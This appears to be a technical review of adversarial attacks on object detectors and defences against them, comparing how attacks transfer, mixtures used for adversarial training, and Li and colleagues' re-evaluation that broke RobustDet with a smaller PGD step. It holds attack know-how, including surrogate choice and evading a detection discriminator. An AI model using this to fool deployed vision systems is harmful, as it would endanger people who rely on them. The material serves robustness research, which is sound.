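Nazeri and colleagues suggest combining different detectors as a defence, because one attack may not fool them all. That might help, but a Faster R-CNN that has lost nearly half its score is not a reliable backup.

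The study also suggests that a shared backbone is not always enough for an attack to transfer well. Faster R-CNN and the basic DETR both use a ResNet-50, yet the attack was much less effective when transferred between them. OSFD transferred far better between detectors with this backbone, perhaps because it attacks the features directly. Nazeri and colleagues' attacks maximise losses computed on DETR's outputs, so they may partly exploit its head.

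All these tests transfer attacks from DETR to Faster R-CNN. Jayasundara and colleagues cite them as evidence that attacks transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to the DETR family, but Nazeri and colleagues did not test that direction. Attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other, so little can be inferred from their results about whether DETR resists attacks from convolutional surrogates. The benchmark suggests that DETR does not resist them, at least when the attack is OSFD.

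### What could explain DINO's resistance?

If direct attacks defeat DINO, something must make attacks crafted on other models transfer poorly to it. Its transformer architecture is one possible cause, but there are at least four others.

Its Swin-L backbone is far larger than the others. DINO with a Swin-L has 217 million parameters, compared with 48 million for DINO with a ResNet-50. A larger network may use more varied features, so a perturbation computed on a small surrogate would disturb a smaller share of them.

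Large backbones also usually have more extensive pre-training. Yahn and colleagues report that the Swin-L they tested was pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger collection of labelled photographs than the ImageNet-1k set common for smaller backbones. The extra pre-training could have taught it features that the surrogates lack.

DINO's high clean score is another possible explanation, though YOLOX's results are evidence against it. DetecBench is little help here because it does not measure transfer, and it describes the relation between clean accuracy and white-box reliability as weakly positive in one place and absent in another.

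Finally, DINO never served as a surrogate, because the published code for CAA, EBAD and OSFD needs older versions of MMDetection that do not include it. This cannot be the whole explanation either, since FCOS, DETR and YOLOX never served as surrogates and did much worse. But each of those three has a backbone that is the same as or similar to a surrogate's. The most similar surrogate backbone to DINO's Swin-L was the much smaller Swin-T in Mask R-CNN, so DINO may have lacked a similar enough surrogate.

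### An experiment to separate the explanations

The fairest test would keep DINO's head and change only the backbone. Yahn and colleagues used three versions that would suit this purpose.

| Backbone of DINO | Type | Total parameters | Clean score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 48 million | 49.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 219 million | 55.4 |
| Swin-L | transformer | 217 million | 56.8 |

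The most useful comparison is between the detectors with ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L backbones. They have the same type of head and nearly the same size and clean score, and both backbones were pre-trained on ImageNet-22k. The main difference is that only Swin-L is a transformer. Researchers could use OSFD to create adversarial images on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, then test them on all three detectors. If only the Swin-L detector kept most of its score, the transformer backbone would be the likely reason. If the ConvNeXt-L detector did equally well, size or pre-training would be a better explanation.

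To separate the effect of model size from that of pre-training, researchers would need a ConvNeXt-L pre-trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k. They could test the role of accuracy by stopping training of the Swin-L version early, when its clean score is near the 49.2 of the ResNet-50 version. If it already resisted transferred attacks then, its accuracy could not be the reason.

The same three detectors should then serve as surrogates. OSFD's published code does not support DINO, but adapting it should be possible because the attack needs only the backbone's features. Perturbations computed on the ResNet-50 version of DINO would show whether a shared head helps an attack transfer to the Swin-L version. DETA would be a good surrogate for testing the effect of a shared backbone, because it combines a Swin-L with a different head. If adversarial images computed on DETA reduced DINO's score to near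 zero, DINO's resistance in the benchmark would mostly reflect the choice of surrogates.

Every comparison should use the same limit on the perturbation, the same image size and a control with random noise.

The answer matters for security because large pre-trained backbones are often public. If DINO is only safe from attacks computed on small or unrelated models, an attacker could download a Swin-L backbone and use it to compute an attack that works.

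## Do the strongest attacks make the best training data?

In the training experiments by Winter and colleagues, the attacks that most damaged an undefended detector mostly also made the best training data. Training on OSFD gave the best average defence, but only because the average includes tests with OSFD itself. A mixture of OSFD images and heavily distorted EBAD images gave a better defence than any single attack.

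### The training experiments

Winter and colleagues defended two of their COCO-trained detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, by fine-tuning each one (continuing its training) on attacked images. They attacked the roughly 5,000 photographs in the VOC2007 training and validation sets and kept the correct boxes and labels. YOLOv3 went through the images 50 times and Faster R-CNN 20 times, always with a learning rate of 0.0001.

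Each adversarial training set was computed once, before training. At 44 seconds per image, one set of OSFD images takes about 60 hours on the graphics card used for timing. Computing a new set for each of YOLOv3's 50 training passes would take about four months. The OSFD and EBAD images were made to attack the detector being defended. CAA and PhantomSponges used the same surrogates as in the attack comparison.

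The experiment had two controls, the original detector without fine-tuning and a detector fine-tuned on clean VOC images. The second control is important because clean fine-tuning alone raised YOLOv3's mAP against EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues suggest that the detector became better suited to VOC photographs. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so perturbations computed on the old weights may be less effective against the new ones. Against OSFD, clean fine-tuning raised mAP only from 6.6 to 8.3.

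Each detector was then tested against eight attacks: CAA at ε = 10 and 30, EBAD at ε = 10, 30 and 50, OSFD computed on YOLOv3 and on Faster R-CNN, and PhantomSponges. The table shows the clean mAP, the average mAP over the eight attacks and the mAP under the most damaging one. The averages here and below are calculated from the scores that Winter and colleagues report.

| Fine-tuned on | YOLOv3, clean | YOLOv3, average | YOLOv3, worst | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, average | Faster R-CNN, worst |
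|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 21.3 | 6.0 | 79.3 | 21.1 | 3.4 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 31.3 | 8.3 | 80.4 | 25.4 | 3.6 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 49.4 | 27.3 | 78.1 | 34.9 | 7.9 |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 75.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 76.7 | 59.2 | 35.2 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 49.4 | 74.9 | 60.0 | 33.3 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 65.0 | 53.0 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 38.0 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 67.0 | 53.5 | 74.5 | 65.4 | 51.5 |

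Training on any of the adversarial sets gave better results than clean fine-tuning, and the five attacks ranked in the same order on both detectors. Five of the eight tests are mislabelling attacks, so CAA and EBAD count heavily in the average. Weighting the four attack methods equally does not change the order.

PhantomSponges made the weakest training data, probably because it adds the same perturbation to every image. A detector can learn to ignore that one pattern without becoming robust to others. YOLOv3 trained on PhantomSponges scored 73.0 against the same attack, the highest score of any model, but only 27.3 against OSFD.

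### Three meanings of "strongest"

The strongest attack on YOLOv3 depends on how strength is measured. CAA at ε = 30 does the most damage, EBAD at ε = 50 changes the image most, and OSFD transfers best.

| Attack | mAP of undefended YOLOv3 | LPIPS | Drop on four unseen detectors (%) | Average mAP after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, ε = 30 | 6.0 | 0.31 | 28 | 65.0 |
| OSFD | 6.6 | 0.20 | 73 | 67.0 |
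| EBAD, ε = 50 | 18.1 | 0.62 | not reported | 64.1 |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 22.0 | 0.11 | not reported | 52.8 |
| PhantomSponges | 63.7 | 0.23 | 15 | 49.4 |

The damage an attack does predicts the results of training on it well. Only CAA and OSFD are out of order, and they differ by 0.6 points in damage and 2 points in the average after training. Transfer gives the right order, but only three of the attacks have a transfer figure. Visibility predicts the results poorly, since PhantomSponges changes images more visibly than OSFD, but training on it produces a much weaker defence.

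These five attacks differ in much more than their strength, so the ranking does not show that strength makes them good training data. EBAD gives a cleaner test because Winter and colleagues trained on it at two strengths. Raising ε from 10 to 50 damages the undefended YOLOv3 only slightly more, yet it raises the average after training by 11 points. On Faster R-CNN, the same change raises the average by less than a point. That model gains 9 points against EBAD at ε = 50 but loses about 2 against OSFD and PhantomSponges.

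The larger budget has less room to improve Faster R-CNN because the smaller one already works well on it. Against CAA at ε = 30, training on EBAD at ε = 10 raises Faster R-CNN's score from 8.0 with clean fine-tuning to 67.5. It raises YOLOv3's score only from 17.1 to 38.1. It is unclear why the two detectors respond so differently.

Training on larger perturbations also lowers clean accuracy. Raising EBAD's training ε from 10 to 50 reduces clean mAP from 75.4 to 68.7 on YOLOv3 and from 76.7 to 74.9 on Faster R-CNN. The YOLOv3 model trained at ε = 50 even scores slightly higher on EBAD images at ε = 10 (70.0) than on clean ones, which would be odd if the attacker had computed those images on the defended model.

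### Does training on one attack protect against another?

*LipSSD* (2026) points out that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack objective, budget and loss, which may limit protection against unseen attacks. The next table shows how well training on each of the three best training attacks protected against the other two. In the table, OSFD is computed on the same type of detector as the one being tested.

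| Trained on | YOLOv3: CAA, ε = 30 | YOLOv3: EBAD, ε = 50 | YOLOv3: OSFD | Faster R-CNN: CAA, ε = 30 | Faster R-CNN: EBAD, ε = 50 | Faster R-CNN: OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, ε = 30 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 70.3 | 59.0 | 38.0 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 68.6 | 64.5 | 33.7 |
| OSFD | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.5 | 51.5 | 67.4 |

Training YOLOv3 on OSFD protects it against CAA almost as well as training on CAA does, and the OSFD-trained model scores above 65 against both CAA and EBAD. But against OSFD, the CAA-trained model scores 16 points lower than the OSFD-trained one, and on Faster R-CNN that gap is 29 points. Winter and colleagues conclude that robustness does not transfer well from weaker attacks to stronger ones.

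This is true of EBAD only up to ε = 30. At ε = 50, the OSFD-trained YOLOv3 scores 53.5 against EBAD, not much better than the 49.4 that the EBAD-trained model scores against OSFD. The gap is much larger on Faster R-CNN, where the corresponding scores are 51.5 and 33.7.

OSFD's first place also depends on which attacks the test includes. Neither the CAA-trained nor the OSFD-trained model was trained on EBAD or PhantomSponges images. On the four tests that use those images, the CAA-trained model has the higher average on both detectors, 66.7 against 64.4 on YOLOv3 and 66.7 against 63.2 on Faster R-CNN. OSFD is still the safer choice of the two for training, because real attackers can use OSFD and a detector trained without it is weak against it.

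AP_loc and CSR suggest that CAA training does not teach a detector to place boxes accurately under OSFD. Under that attack, the CAA-trained Faster R-CNN has a CSR of 67.1 but an AP_loc of 45.4, which suggests that many confident boxes are in the wrong places. On clean images, the two scores are 6 points apart. After training on OSFD images, CSR is 82.0 and AP_loc is 74.6 under the same attack.

The OSFD-trained Faster R-CNN has the opposite weakness. EBAD at ε = 50 lowers its CSR by 21 points and its AP_loc by 11 compared with clean images, so the attack harms labelling more than localisation. At ε = 10, the drops are only 4 and 2 points. OSFD training therefore protects against mislabelling, but not when the perturbation is much larger than those used in training.

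### How many of the images should be adversarial?

Winter and colleagues also trained on sets in which only 25, 50 or 75 percent of the images were adversarial and the rest were clean. The table gives the results for OSFD.

| Share of OSFD images | YOLOv3, clean | YOLOv3, average under attack | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.8 | 31.3 | 80.4 | 25.4 |
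| 25% | 74.1 | 62.6 | 77.8 | 63.0 |
| 50% | 71.8 | 64.1 | 76.6 | 64.9 |
| 75% | 72.8 | 65.2 | 75.7 | 65.6 |
| 100% | 73.5 | 67.0 | 74.5 | 65.4 |

The first quarter of OSFD images brings 88 percent of the total gain on YOLOv3 and 94 percent on Faster R-CNN. CAA needs a larger share, mainly to protect against attacks outside the training set. As the share of CAA images rises from 25 to 100 percent, Faster R-CNN's score against CAA at ε = 30 increases only from 64.5 to 70.3, but its score against OSFD increases from 12.9 to 38.0.

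Winter and colleagues conclude that training only on attacked images is probably the most efficient choice. They base this on YOLOv3, which loses only 2.3 points of clean mAP when all the training images are OSFD images. Faster R-CNN loses 5.9 points. Raising the share of OSFD images from 75% to 100% lowers its clean mAP by 1.2 points and leaves its average under attack practically unchanged.

Whether to train only on OSFD images depends on how often attacks occur. Compared with a 25 percent share, training only on these images lowers Faster R-CNN's score by 3.3 points on clean images and raises it by 2.4 under attack. If the overall score is roughly the average of the two, weighted by how many images are attacked, it improves only when more than about 58 percent of images are attacked. For YOLOv3 the threshold is about 12 percent. It would therefore make sense to include a few clean images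 when training a Faster R-CNN that will be used mostly on ordinary photographs.

### Mixing two attacks

A detector trained on OSFD is still vulnerable to strong EBAD perturbations, and one trained on EBAD is still vulnerable to OSFD. Winter and colleagues therefore combined the attacks in one training set. Each photograph appears once, under one attack, so a mixed set is no larger than a single-attack set.

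| Training set | YOLOv3, clean | YOLOv3, average | YOLOv3, worst | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, average | Faster R-CNN, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% OSFD | 73.5 | 67.0 | 53.5 | 74.5 | 65.4 | 51.5 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% clean | 72.8 | 65.2 | 51.3 | 75.7 | 65.6 | 54.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% CAA (ε = 30) | 73.1 | 68.2 | 58.4 | 74.5 | 66.8 | 54.2 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% CAA (ε = 30) | 72.2 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 74.6 | 66.7 | 54.7 |
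| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 73.0 | 69.7 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 67.8 | 62.1 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% EBAD (ε = 50) | 71.9 | 69.1 | 65.2 | 73.5 | 67.5 | 61.7 |
| 25% OSFD, 75% EBAD (ε = 50) | 70.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 | 72.4 | 66.5 | 58.8 |

The mixture of 75 percent OSFD and 25 percent EBAD has the highest average on both detectors. It improves the average by only two or three points over OSFD alone, but it raises the worst score by about 11 points. The worst score matters more for security because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best.

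The row with 25 percent clean images is a useful control because it has as many OSFD images as the best mixture. On YOLOv3, replacing those clean images with EBAD images raises the average from 65.2 to 69.7 and leaves the clean score about the same. On Faster R-CNN, it raises the average from 65.6 to 67.8 but lowers the clean score by 1.4 points.

The next table compares OSFD alone with the best mixture on individual attacks.

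| Test attack | YOLOv3, OSFD only | YOLOv3, mixture | Faster R-CNN, OSFD only | Faster R-CNN, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 53.5 | 64.8 | 51.5 | 62.1 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 65.2 | 70.0 | 61.0 | 67.5 |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 65.1 | 69.6 | 65.5 | 68.8 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 72.5 |
| OSFD, same detector | 69.1 | 68.9 | 67.4 | 65.8 |
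| PhantomSponges | 65.4 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 |

About half of the total gain comes from the test on EBAD at ε = 50, an attack that is also in the training set. The results for CAA are better evidence of general robustness, because the mixture contains no CAA images. Against CAA at ε = 30, mAP rises by 4.5 points on YOLOv3 and 3.3 on Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv3, the EBAD mixture even does better against CAA than the corresponding CAA mixture does (69.6 vs. 67.5). But CAA and EBAD work in similar ways, so these results are weak evidence of how the mixture would cope with a different kind of attack.

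Winter and colleagues argue that the mixture works because its attacks complement each other, with OSFD mainly disrupting how detectors find objects and EBAD mainly changing the objects' labels. The size of the perturbations could explain the results just as well. The mixture helps against EBAD and CAA at high strength but hardly at all at ε = 10, although the attacks have the same aims at every strength. CAA also changes labels, but adding CAA images to the OSFD set helps much less than adding EBAD images, which are more heavily distorted.

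Two more mixtures could distinguish between these explanations. Combining OSFD with EBAD at ε = 10 would add a different aim without large perturbations, while combining OSFD with a high-budget version of itself would add only large perturbations. If the second mixture worked as well as the best one so far, this benefit would not require attacks with different aims.

### How much of this could be chance?

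Winter and colleagues report a single training run for each model, with no error bars. A second run with the images in a different order would give slightly different scores. Averaging over eight attacks does not remove this variation, because all eight scores come from the same trained model.

The partly attacked sets give a rough idea of its size. More OSFD images should gradually lower the clean score, but YOLOv3's scores at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent are 74.1, 71.8, 72.8 and 73.5. The scores for EBAD at ε = 10 also dip at 50 percent and then recover (75.0, 73.7, 74.4, 75.4). Chance is the simpler explanation for both dips, though there may be some unknown reason. If it is chance, differences of one or two points on YOLOv3 are weak evidence of a real effect. Faster R-CNN seems steadier, since its clean score falls at every step for all four attacks in this experiment.

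By this standard, OSFD's lead of 2 points over CAA on YOLOv3 is uncertain, while its lead of 4.4 points on Faster R-CNN is more convincing. Adding CAA images to the OSFD set improves results by about a point on average, but this could be chance on either detector, and Winter and colleagues call the improvement minor. A set with equal parts of OSFD, CAA and clean images does no better on average than OSFD alone.

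The gain against EBAD at ε = 50 is too large and consistent to be due to chance. All three OSFD–EBAD mixtures score between 64.8 and 66.2 on YOLOv3 and between 62.1 and 64.8 on Faster R-CNN, compared with 53.5 and 51.5 for OSFD alone. The best proportion is less certain because the averages differ by only 1.3 points, although both the average and the clean score fall on both detectors as the share of EBAD rises from 25 to 75 percent.

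The AP_loc and CSR scores also cannot show which proportion is best, because the last two rows of the table reporting them for YOLOv3's mixtures appear to be swapped in the first version of the paper.

### Earlier work on training against several attacks

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, had already found that the attack with the most general objective need not make the best training data. They trained the one-stage detector SSD on VOC images with a budget of 8, and computed new adversarial images for every batch with a single gradient step. They compared four ways of doing this:

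- **Classification:** raise only the loss for the labels.
- **Localisation:** raise only the loss for the boxes.
- **Joint:** raise the sum of both losses.
- **Selected:** compute a classification attack and a localisation attack separately, then train on whichever gives the higher total loss.

The table shows mAP on clean images and under four attacks. RAP is an older attack on the region proposals of two-stage detectors.

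| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localisation | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Joint | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Selected | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Training on the joint attack produced the model with the lowest clean score, and that model did worse than the selected one under every attack. In principle, the joint attack should be the strongest because it targets the whole loss directly, but Zhang and Wang explain that the gradients of the two losses often point in different directions, so adding them produces a poor compromise. With only one gradient step, the joint attack may also have failed to reach a higher loss than the better of the two separate attacks.

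The selected version loses 24 points of clean mAP, far more than any model in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, and its scores under attack are much lower. The two studies used different detectors, and Zhang and Wang trained theirs from scratch on freshly computed attacks, so the comparison does not show that the newer method is better.

Defending against several kinds of perturbation has been studied more in image classification than in object detection. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two strategies. "Avg" trains on the adversarial images from every attack, and "max" trains only on the one that gives the highest loss for each original image. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes a third strategy, which picks one type of attack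 at random each time. The mixtures in the benchmark are closest to this third strategy, except that Winter and colleagues assigned an attack to each photograph once, before training.

Tramèr and Boneh found that models trained to resist several types of perturbation usually have error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained on each type separately. They also constructed a simple case in which this trade-off is unavoidable. A classifier has to tell two classes apart using one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the class. The weak features, for example 10,000 of them, are each barely better than noise, with an average of 0.02 in the direction of the correct class.

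An attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 can reverse the average of all the weak features but cannot flip the strong one. A second attacker, whose changes can total at most 2, can flip the strong feature but would need a total of 400 to reverse the weak ones. Relying on the strong feature therefore protects against only the first attacker, and relying on the weak features protects against only the second. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier's error, averaged over the two attackers, is at least 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

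The conflict looks much milder in the detector benchmark. On YOLOv3, the best mixture loses 0.2 points against OSFD and 1.2 against EBAD at ε = 50, compared with models trained only on the attack being tested. On Faster R-CNN, it loses 1.6 and 2.4 points, respectively. This may be because OSFD and EBAD both make small changes across the whole image, so resisting them may require similar features. Tramèr and Boneh used more varied perturbations, including rotations.

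A model with good average robustness can still be weak against one attack. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found that both "avg" and "max" can produce models that resist some perturbations well and others badly. Their alternative builds a single perturbation in steps, each time trying one move of every type and keeping the one that raises the loss most. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, this raised accuracy from 40.6 to 47.0 percent against an attacker who could choose among three perturbation types. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) also found a small advantage for training against the worst case instead of the average.

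A detector could use the same idea by training on whichever attack is currently most effective against it. The benchmark instead fixes each attack's share of the training images, so even if a detector learns to resist OSFD early on, three quarters of the images will still come from OSFD.

Testing each mixture on an attack outside it would show how general its protection is. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) did this for classifiers that recognise faked faces, training them on two attacks and testing them on a third. More varied training attacks generally improved robustness to the unseen one, but the benefit depended heavily on how closely the test data resembled the training data. In the detector benchmark, PhantomSponges is the closest thing to an unrelated attack outside the best mixture. It lowers YOLOv3's mAP by 5.6 points after training on the mixture, compared with 11.9 after clean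 fine-tuning. Some protection therefore carries over, although PhantomSponges was a weak attack to begin with.

Even good results against every attack in the training set can be misleading. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier of handwritten digits on three types of gradient attack, and it seemed to resist all three. Its accuracy fell to 52 percent when they used attacks that need no gradients. The training had made the gradients useless for finding two of the three types of perturbation, but those perturbations could still fool the classifier.

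## Does the defence hold when the attacker adapts to it?

To measure a defence's protection, testers must let the attacker compute new perturbations on the defended detector. Li and colleagues did this for three published defences. One of them, RobustDet, scored 0.7 under attack instead of the claimed 41.5, while the other two scored about 20. Starting the training from a more robust backbone raised Faster R-CNN's score to 32. The Faster R-CNN that Winter and colleagues defended scores twice as high, but probably against images that target the undefended detector.

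### Recomputing the attack during training

The standard form of adversarial training looks for the detector parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest loss under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, \theta, y) \Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images, and the minimum outside is ordinary training. Every change to the parameters changes which perturbation does the most damage, so the attack has to be run again at every training step. Winter and colleagues ran it only once, on the detector's parameters before training.

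Recomputing the attack is expensive. With ten steps of PGD, each update of the parameters takes eleven gradient computations instead of one. Li and colleagues therefore use FreeAT, a method from image classification that gets the attack almost for free. It relies on the fact that a single backward pass through the network can give the gradient for the parameters and the gradient for the pixels. Training then works like this:

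1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images and run the detector.
2. Compute both gradients in one backward pass.
3. Change the parameters to lower the loss, and change the perturbation to raise it.
4. Do this four times with the same batch, then move on to the next batch and keep the perturbation.

To make up for the repeats, the number of passes through the dataset is cut by a factor of four, from 24 to 6 for Faster R-CNN, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

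The perturbation moves by the whole budget at each step. With a budget of 8, the change to a pixel value goes from 0 to +8 or −8, and from +8 it either stays there or returns to 0. Training the detector on this crude attack works about as well as training it on PGD. The table shows AP at the 0.5 threshold for a Faster R-CNN on VOC images, before and after an attack on the class labels with a budget of 8.

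| Training attack | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FreeAT, 2 repeats | 75.7 | 25.7 |
| FreeAT, 4 repeats | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| FreeAT, 6 repeats | 64.7 | 31.1 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 68.9 | 32.4 |

With only two repeats, the perturbation has little time to adapt to each batch, so the detector keeps more of its clean accuracy and gains less protection. Six repeats give lower clean accuracy and less protection than four, perhaps because the detector then makes fewer passes through the dataset.

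### What should the training attack maximise?

A detector's loss has several parts, so the attacker in the inner problem can choose what to maximise. The simplest choice is the plain detection loss, which sums the label loss $l_{\text{cls}}$ and the box loss $l_{\text{reg}}$ over all objects. Two well-known methods use more elaborate objectives instead.

MTD, from 2019, is Zhang and Wang's method of training on the more damaging of a label attack and a box attack. Li and colleagues write its objective as

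$$L_{\text{MTD}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \max\big(l_{\text{cls}}^{(i)},\, l_{\text{reg}}^{(i)}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of objects. Suppose a car has a label loss of 2.0 and a box loss of 0.5, and a cyclist has a label loss of 0.3 and a box loss of 0.9. The plain loss is 3.7. The MTD loss is 2.0 + 0.9 = 2.9, and its gradient pushes only on the car's label and the cyclist's box.

CWAT, from 2021, deals with the fact that some classes are much more common than others. It gives each object a weight $w_i$ that depends on how many objects of its class are in the image:

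$$L_{\text{CWAT}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \big(l_{\text{cls}}^{(i)} + l_{\text{reg}}^{(i)}\big)$$

In a photograph of nine people and one dog, the people make up about nine tenths of the plain loss, so an attack on that loss may largely ignore the dog. If each object's loss is divided by the number of objects of its class in the photograph, the dog counts as much as all nine people together.

RobustDet, from 2022, changes the detector as well as the training. As *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* describes it, a small discriminator network estimates whether the incoming image is clean or adversarial, and the detector's convolutional layers use different weights for the two cases. Another component tries to reconstruct a clean image from the adversarial one. The design is appealing because the detector doesn't have to compromise between clean and attacked images.

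### How a smaller step broke RobustDet

Li and colleagues posted their re-evaluation in 2023 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025. They trained on 16,551 VOC images and tested on the 4,952 images of the VOC2007 test set. The attacker had full access to the defended detector and ran 20 iterations of PGD with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The papers that introduced the three defences had used weaker attacks, either a single-step attack or PGD with a step size equal to the budget.

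The table gives AP at the 0.5 threshold. SSD is the older one-stage detector on which earlier papers tested their defences.

| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, label attack | SSD, box attack | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, label attack | Faster R-CNN, box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Plain loss | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
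| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

RobustDet scored 41.5 under the label attack in its original paper. Li and colleagues used the published code and trained model, kept the same budget and changed only the attack's step size. The score fell to 0.7, lower than that of an undefended SSD.

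They traced the failure to the discriminator, which detected only large perturbations. With a step of 8, PGD changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget in the first update, so the discriminator flags the image and the detector switches to its robust weights. With a step of 2, the discriminator still classifies the image as clean after the first update. The detector therefore keeps using its weights for clean images, which are probably about as vulnerable as those of an ordinary detector. The perturbation can still grow to 8 in later steps, but the attacker's gradient also runs through the discriminator, so those steps can presumably keep the image classified as clean.

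RobustDet lost less than a point of clean accuracy, while every other defence in the table lost about 20. That could have been a warning, since such a small loss is a good reason to attack a defence harder, even though it doesn't prove that the defence is broken.

The correction has been slow to spread. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, from 2026, still describes RobustDet as scoring higher than MTD and CWAT on both clean and adversarial images. The problem also extends to panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects. An earlier attack reduced an undefended model's quality score to 12.3, while Li and colleagues' attack reduced it to 1.5, so defences tested only with the earlier attack may also look better than they are.

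MTD and CWAT protect the detector, but no better than the plain loss does. Under attack, the three methods differ by at most 1.4 points. Zhang and Wang reported 29.1 for MTD under a label attack on SSD, compared with 19.6 here, though the two training set-ups also differ. A special loss appears to help only on SSD with the improved training described below, where CWAT scores 27.7 under the label attack and the plain loss scores 25.2. On Faster R-CNN the two are equal.

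Even these scores are upper limits on robustness, because a better attack could lower all of them, including those of the defences that held up. Li and colleagues left out AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that researchers commonly use on classifiers, because it is slow on detectors and partly specific to classification.

### Starting from a robust backbone

All three defences began with a backbone pre-trained on clean images and used adversarial training only for the detection task. Li and colleagues argue that this is the wrong order, because adversarial training needs a lot of data and detection datasets are much smaller than ImageNet, the usual dataset for pre-training.

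As a remedy, Li and colleagues start from a ResNet-50 that other researchers had already adversarially trained on ImageNet and made public. They then train the whole detector with FreeAT, using AdamW and a learning rate for the backbone that is a tenth of the head's. With the plain loss, this raises Faster R-CNN's score under the label attack from 19.0 to 32.2 and its clean score from 58.5 to 69.7. SSD gains less, rising from 20.7 to 25.2 under attack and from 54.8 to 58.2 on clean images. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to Faster R-CNN's higher image resolution.

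They also varied the parts of the method separately. The table shows results for Faster R-CNN with AdamW throughout.

| Backbone at the start | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet training | normal | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Clean ImageNet and VOC training | normal | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial ImageNet training | normal | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Adversarial ImageNet training | one fifth | 63.4 | 28.5 |
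| Adversarial ImageNet training | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Adversarial ImageNet training | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

At the normal learning rate, the robust backbone is hardly better than an ordinary one, so detection training must destroy most of what the backbone had learned. If the backbone is frozen and only the head is trained, the detector still reaches 30.0. Most of its robustness therefore comes from the ImageNet training, and detection training mainly needs to preserve it. The optimiser also matters, since with SGD the robust backbone reaches 29.0 even at the normal learning rate.

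Longer training cannot replace an adversarially pre-trained backbone. Li and colleagues trained detectors with ordinary backbones for up to ten times as long, but these detectors' robustness levelled off well below that of the new method. So although adversarial pre-training takes three to four times as much computation as clean pre-training, the gain does not come simply from the extra computation. Developers who use a public robust backbone don't have to do the pre-training themselves.

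A small experiment on a classifier suggests why the backbone matters so much. Li and colleagues split a ResNet-50 into an early and a late half with about the same number of parameters, then adversarially trained one half while keeping the other fixed. Accuracy under attack was 38.6 percent when they trained the early half and 9.9 percent when they trained the late half. This fits their explanation that perturbations grow from layer to layer, so a network has to suppress them early. Because the experiment split a backbone rather than a detector, it is only indirect evidence about heads.

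### Three heads and a newer backbone

On COCO, Li and colleagues tested the same method with three very different heads, using a budget of 4, which is half the budget they used on VOC. Each cell shows AP at the 0.5 threshold, first on clean images and then under the label attack. All columns except the last use a ResNet-50.

| Head | Standard training | Adversarial training, ordinary backbone | Adversarial training, robust backbone | Adversarial training, robust ConvNeXt-T |
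|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
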